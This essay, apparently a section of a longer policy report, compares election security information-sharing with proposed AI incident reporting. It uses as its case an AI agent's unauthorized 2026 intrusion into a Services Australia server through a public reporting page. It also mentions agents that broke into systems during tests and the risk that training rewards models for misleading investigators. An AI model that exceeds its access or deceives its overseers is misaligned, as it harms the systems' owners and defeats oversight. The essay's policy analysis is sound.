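Some AI incidents could involve rival governments as well as companies. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for an attack by the United States. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026).

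The two governments would probably use such a mechanism to say that an event was an accident, or to ask whether the other side knew about it. Unlike the members of an ISAC, they would have little reason to give each other technical details that could help in a real attack. Even a bare explanation can be useful if the other side believes it. The Georgia firewall dispute lasted seven months because there was no such explanation, even though the state and DHS were not rivals.

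The proposal would also depend on what each government knew. American officials could not have warned anyone about the Medicare intrusion until OpenAI found it and chose to tell them.

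## Which parts of the election model carry over to AI?

The EI-ISAC's way of handling reports would transfer to AI fairly well, but its membership would be harder to copy. AI developers compete with one another, unlike election offices. Their own systems also caused the harm in the 2026 break-ins, whereas outsiders caused most of the trouble that election offices reported.

### Members who compete

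Voluntary membership worked in elections because reporting an incident carried little risk. Election offices do not compete for voters, so a clerk could admit to a phishing attack without losing any, and CIS left the office's name out. An AI developer that reports a break-in by its own agent may lose customers to a competitor and give evidence to a regulator. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared nine American industries and concluded that competition could discourage voluntary reports about AI. Developers have already been reluctant to share details of their models and training data, which others may need in order to learn from a failure. In *Thoughts*, a post about CISA's AI tabletop exercise, the blogger josephtlucas adds that a broad group could include a company's customers and suppliers as well as its competitors.

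Companies can share reports even when they compete. Banks do so through FS-ISAC because the same criminals attack all of them. AI misuse reports are similar, and OpenAI and Meta have already cooperated against scammers. A jailbreak that works on every company's models is also fairly safe to share, since no company gains an advantage from it. Voluntary membership works least well for AI incidents, because the company with the most information is often the one at fault.

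A nonprofit host worked for elections because CIS already had an operations room and members in every state. No AI organization has comparable contacts among likely victims. The Frontier Model Forum is a nonprofit, but its members are the developers whose failures a center would hear about. An AI host would need to be independent of both those companies and the government.

The federal government paid for free services that attracted election offices unable to afford their own. Hospitals and small towns that use AI are also short of money for security, but nobody has offered to pay for services for them. Large developers can buy whatever security they want and would value legal protection more. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, a trade group, calls liability protection and safe harbors "the strongest behavioral lever" and wants Congress to extend the protections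 in the 2015 information-sharing law explicitly to AI.

### Sensors, names and dates

Albert sensors worked because many offices could send a copy of their traffic to one operations center without revealing much. The nearest AI counterpart is the software that runs an agent and records its actions. Nvidia's Justin Boitano compared this software to an aircraft's flight recorder in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). But these records can contain customers' conversations and trade secrets, so few developers would stream them to a shared center.

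A center could instead do what CIS did with signatures. It would send developers a description of a dangerous pattern, and each developer would search its own records and return only the matches. Anthropic did a version of this without a center when it searched its tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

Automated searches would still miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. An AI center would need staff to take calls, as CIS did.

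Removing the sender's name protected election offices because there were about 10,000 of them. Only six companies signed the White House accord in September. If an alert described an agent from one of the six, the other five could often guess whose it was. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting AI agent incidents, suggests replacing written accounts with standard categories, each broad enough to contain many reports. That would hide the sender better, but a developer searching its records needs to know exactly what the agent did. Anonymity would work much better for victims and deployers, because there are so many of them.

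The online situation room depended on everyone knowing the election date. AI incidents have no set date, but most of the known break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, which companies schedule. A center could open a similar room during especially risky tests, so that a hospital or website owner who noticed an intruder could quickly find out whether a test had gone wrong. The room would help only if someone noticed the intrusion as it happened.

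Disclosing flaws through vendors worked for voting machines, though slowly, because one manufacturer could write the patch and the states knew where the machines were. The same approach works for ordinary software flaws in AI products, but not for jailbreaks that nobody can fully patch or downloaded models that nobody can recall.

### A center for developers or for everyone else

A center for AI developers would have few members, and they could easily pay for it. It could tell one company about another's escaped agent within hours, and companies could compare jailbreaks before publishing them. It would miss whatever its members failed to notice or chose not to mention, and much of what happens with downloaded models. It would also have no obvious contact in a police department.

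A center for state agencies, hospitals, local governments and other organizations that deploy AI or suffer from its failures would be much closer to the EI-ISAC. These organizations are numerous, often short of security staff, and mostly don't compete over security. They can also hear about problems that developers don't. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81 percent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 percent to the manufacturer, and 10 percent to a government agency. If people treat AI the same way, a patient misled by a hospital's chatbot will probably complain to the hospital.

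This center would be bad at explaining incidents and would miss some entirely. Pooling reports from victims does not help if, as in Philadelphia, none of them knows there is anything to report.

Existing ISACs already have many of the members that the second center would need. Adding AI specialists to the MS-ISAC and the health industry's center would be cheaper than creating a new center, and it would answer the IT-ISAC's objection that sector centers understand their members best. Developers would then need a single place to send reports that concern outsiders. The Coast Guard's National Response Center takes single reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each one to the right federal agency.

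### The Medicare intrusion, hour by hour

Suppose such a center had existed in September 2026, with an analyst on duty all night and contacts at Australian agencies. The table starts when OpenAI actually sent its email, but every later time in the middle column is an assumption.

| Time in Australia | With a center (assumed) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, September 10, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI sends its report to the center | OpenAI emailed Services Australia's public inbox |
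| 3:00 a.m. | An analyst reads it and calls OpenAI to ask which server is affected and whether the agent is still active | Nobody had read the email |
| 4:00 a.m. | The center calls Services Australia's security team and the Australian Signals Directorate | Staff found the email at 2:12 p.m. on Friday |
| Noon | Other developers receive a description of the agent's method, without the victim's name | The incident was public by September 24 |
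| 5:00 p.m. | The Signals Directorate informs the prime minister's office | The office heard nine days after the email |
| Friday, September 11, 4:00 a.m. | Services Australia confirms the flaw after a day's work | It confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, September 15 |

The 4 a.m. call is realistic because Services Australia's security operations center runs around the clock. According to Information Age, its analysts worked on the flaw overnight after learning of it. OpenAI's email also contained enough detail for a useful warning. Without an account or password, the agent had used a public reporting page to make the server carry out instructions, and had created a small test file on the server. Other developers could have searched for similar behavior, and other agencies could have checked their reporting pages.

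The center would have saved the security team about 34 hours in learning of the problem and about four days in confirming the flaw. It could also have passed on OpenAI's later correction about credentials.

But OpenAI sent the email 83 days after the intrusion. A legal duty to tell the victim within 72 hours would have brought the report forward by 26 days, to August 15. A voluntary center might have saved some of that time by accepting a rough report in confidence, but it could not have made OpenAI send one.

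Shortening the 54 days before OpenAI documented the intrusion would have required closer monitoring by the company, not a center or a reporting deadline. A law that sets a reporting deadline should probably also require such monitoring, because otherwise a company could avoid the deadline by not looking for incidents.

The table may be too optimistic about the Australian government. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later reviewed the incident. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* criticized the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice, but it also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks, not novel incidents like this one. Officials were unsure how unusual the intrusion was, so they did not consider its wider implications early. A technician who got a call at 4 a.m. might still have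 treated the intrusion as a routine software flaw and seen no reason to tell the prime minister's office.

### Pilots, investigators and regulators

Aviation has the most admired system for confidential reports. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA, which does not regulate airlines, removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

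This approach suits near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In a hospital study by Mansouri and colleagues that Wei and Heim cite, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 percent caused major harm. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses involving AI. An AI version could also accept reports from individual employees, which the EI-ISAC did not focus on. For example, an engineer on the OpenAI team that saw agents reaching the internet in May could have reported it to an outside analyst.

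Copying the aviation system has proved difficult. The Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar program, also hosted by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroads joined, and some of those left because they thought it did not work. The FAA had involved the aviation industry early in the design, and it runs some of its other reporting programs with labor unions, which are rare in AI companies. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which also recommends confidential reporting to ease companies' fears for their reputations, warns that attackers could send false reports to distract officials from real ones. A system built to learn from mistakes over months would also not make urgent calls like the one to Services Australia at 4 a.m.

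A separate agency with no power to regulate, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates aviation accidents. Congress requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, determine the probable cause and recommend changes, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. Companies have a reason to cooperate because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

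*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, argues that investigators must be separate from both companies and regulators. Otherwise, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicize them. METR's inquiry at OpenAI, which focused on the week the company had defined as the incident, supports this argument.

Such an investigator could handle only a few of the tens of thousands of AI cases now under review. AI is also harder to investigate than aviation in one respect. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that no reliable method exists to prevent it. Investigators therefore could not rely on a model's explanation and would need logs of what the agent did.

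An investigator's recommendations can also go unheeded. After a midair collision, the NTSB complained in the summer of 2026 that Congress had left for its August recess without acting on a final bill to improve aviation safety.

Of these templates, only mandatory reporting to a regulator could have forced OpenAI to report in August. There is some evidence that such duties change behavior. Kesari, whose 2023 study Wei and Heim cite, found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by an average of 10.1 percent, perhaps because companies became more careful. But some laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also stolen the key. States that closed the loophole had 13.1 percent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches.

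Companies can exploit a vague definition, but a broad one has drawbacks too. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, told Bloomberg Government that sweeping requirements for an AI incident database would burden developers and deployers. A workable reporting duty might therefore cover a narrow, easily recognized event, such as an AI agent getting into someone else's system without permission. The developer would send the victim a brief notice within days and could add details later.

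Reporting can be mandatory without leading to punishment. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the European Union's aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reports, require the removal of identifying details, and protect people from punishment for reporting. Wei and Heim found that systems in the United States seldom pursue both learning and accountability, because the threat of a fine discourages candor. The two findings are compatible if a regulator receives the mandatory notice and a separate body that cannot issue fines collects the fuller account.

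Australia may be the first to try something like this. PM&C's review recommended that the government consider mandatory AI safety reports with deadlines. Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November 2026, but that did not create a duty to report, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that his government also plans a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties".

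### Published proposals

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the industry proposal from August 2026, comes closest to filling the gap in the Medicare case. Its members would have to report any AI system that got into another organization's system without authorization, and certain near misses. They would notify the victim as soon as possible and send the exchange a confidential report within four business days. If OpenAI had been a member, that report would have been due on August 18. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an account of the repairs within 90 days.

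The draft also states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable," so a company would have to report a break-in even if its agent had treated the target as part of a simulation. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names Hugging Face among the draft's contributors, so at least one victim helped write it.

The organizers of SAFE modeled it on the aviation reporting system, but they cannot copy that system's legal protection. Axios reported that SAFE has no formal safe harbor for companies that disclose damaging details. Nvidia's Julien Soriano said there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but it is much easier for a company to agree with a draft than to send SAFE a report that a customer's lawyer might later obtain.

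Others want a government center that is open to more people. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto (2025) asks Congress to create a national hub for voluntary reports from developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI. The reports would give policymakers a clearer view of real failures. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes combining mandatory reporting with voluntary reporting of incidents the law does not cover and a simple channel for the public. This system would catch more incidents than the EI-ISAC's design could, but someone would have to sort through many more complaints. PYMNTS reports that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act in July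 2026, under which companies would report high-risk incidents to the federal government.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) focuses on misuse, particularly by states or groups seeking biological weapons. Hersman, a former director of the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argues that companies cannot design good safeguards without intelligence about real attackers, while the government cannot see how attackers behave inside the companies' products. She proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where cleared staff from both sides would exchange classified information. Ordinary ISACs lack the secure computers and clearances for this, and export-control law can make it safer for a company to withhold a dangerous finding than to share it.

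Hersman would bar officials from using what companies share to punish them, limit companies' liability, and give both sides a role in governing the center. Companies would send suspicious patterns and risky prompts but not logs that identify users. These limits should make companies more willing to take part, though they might also make it harder to find the person behind a threat. She would also have the center prepare less classified versions of its reports for wider use, which DHS did not always do for election officials.

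### Safeguards and their costs

The EI-ISAC nearly closed when one funder withdrew, so an AI center should have several funders. Finding them would be easier for AI than for elections. The cut that ended federal support for the EI-ISAC was about $1 million, and the six companies in the White House accord could cover that amount for less than $170,000 each. An AI center would probably cost more, but the companies could also pay the dues of hospitals and towns that cannot afford them.

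Funding from developers is a risk because they would be paying for the organization that receives complaints about them. Capping each funder at a fifth of the budget would limit any one company's influence, but not the companies' combined influence. It would also mean turning down money when the center is new and needs it most. A reserve covering a year's work would also help, because members would have time to budget for a fee if a funder left.

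The dispute over switchboarding is a reason for the charter to forbid the center from judging whether a statement is true or asking a company to remove it. This rule is harder to write for AI because many AI incidents consist of words that a model produced. The charter could decide which reports the center accepts by the kind of harm involved. The center would accept a report of a fake voting website that steals Social Security numbers or a jailbreak that produces working malware, but not one about a chatbot's opinion of a candidate.

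The drawback is that the center would turn away some reports of real deception. An election office that discovered a convincing AI-generated recording of its director announcing the wrong polling date would have to call the companies itself. A charter would not stop every accusation, but it would give the center a written rule to cite and let critics check whether the center had followed it.

Bipartisan control is useful mainly in a center for deployers, where many members would be state and local officials. Its board could require support from both Republicans and Democrats before changing what the center collects or whom it tells. Such a rule might have kept the EI-ISAC from taking on social media posts, although officials of both parties used that service. The rule could also lead to deadlock, as happened among ERIC's members in 2023.

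In a center for AI developers, the main conflict of interest would be between the companies and the people their systems harm, so balancing the board by political party would not address it. Deployers and past victims would need enough board seats to stop the developers from narrowing the definition of an incident. Developers might then share less, because a deployer on the board, such as a hospital, could also be suing one of them.

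SAFE's draft would admit government agencies only as "non-controlling observers". This would make a political takeover harder, but officials might be less willing to fund a center they do not control, or to give it the kind of intelligence briefings that states could not replace in 2026.
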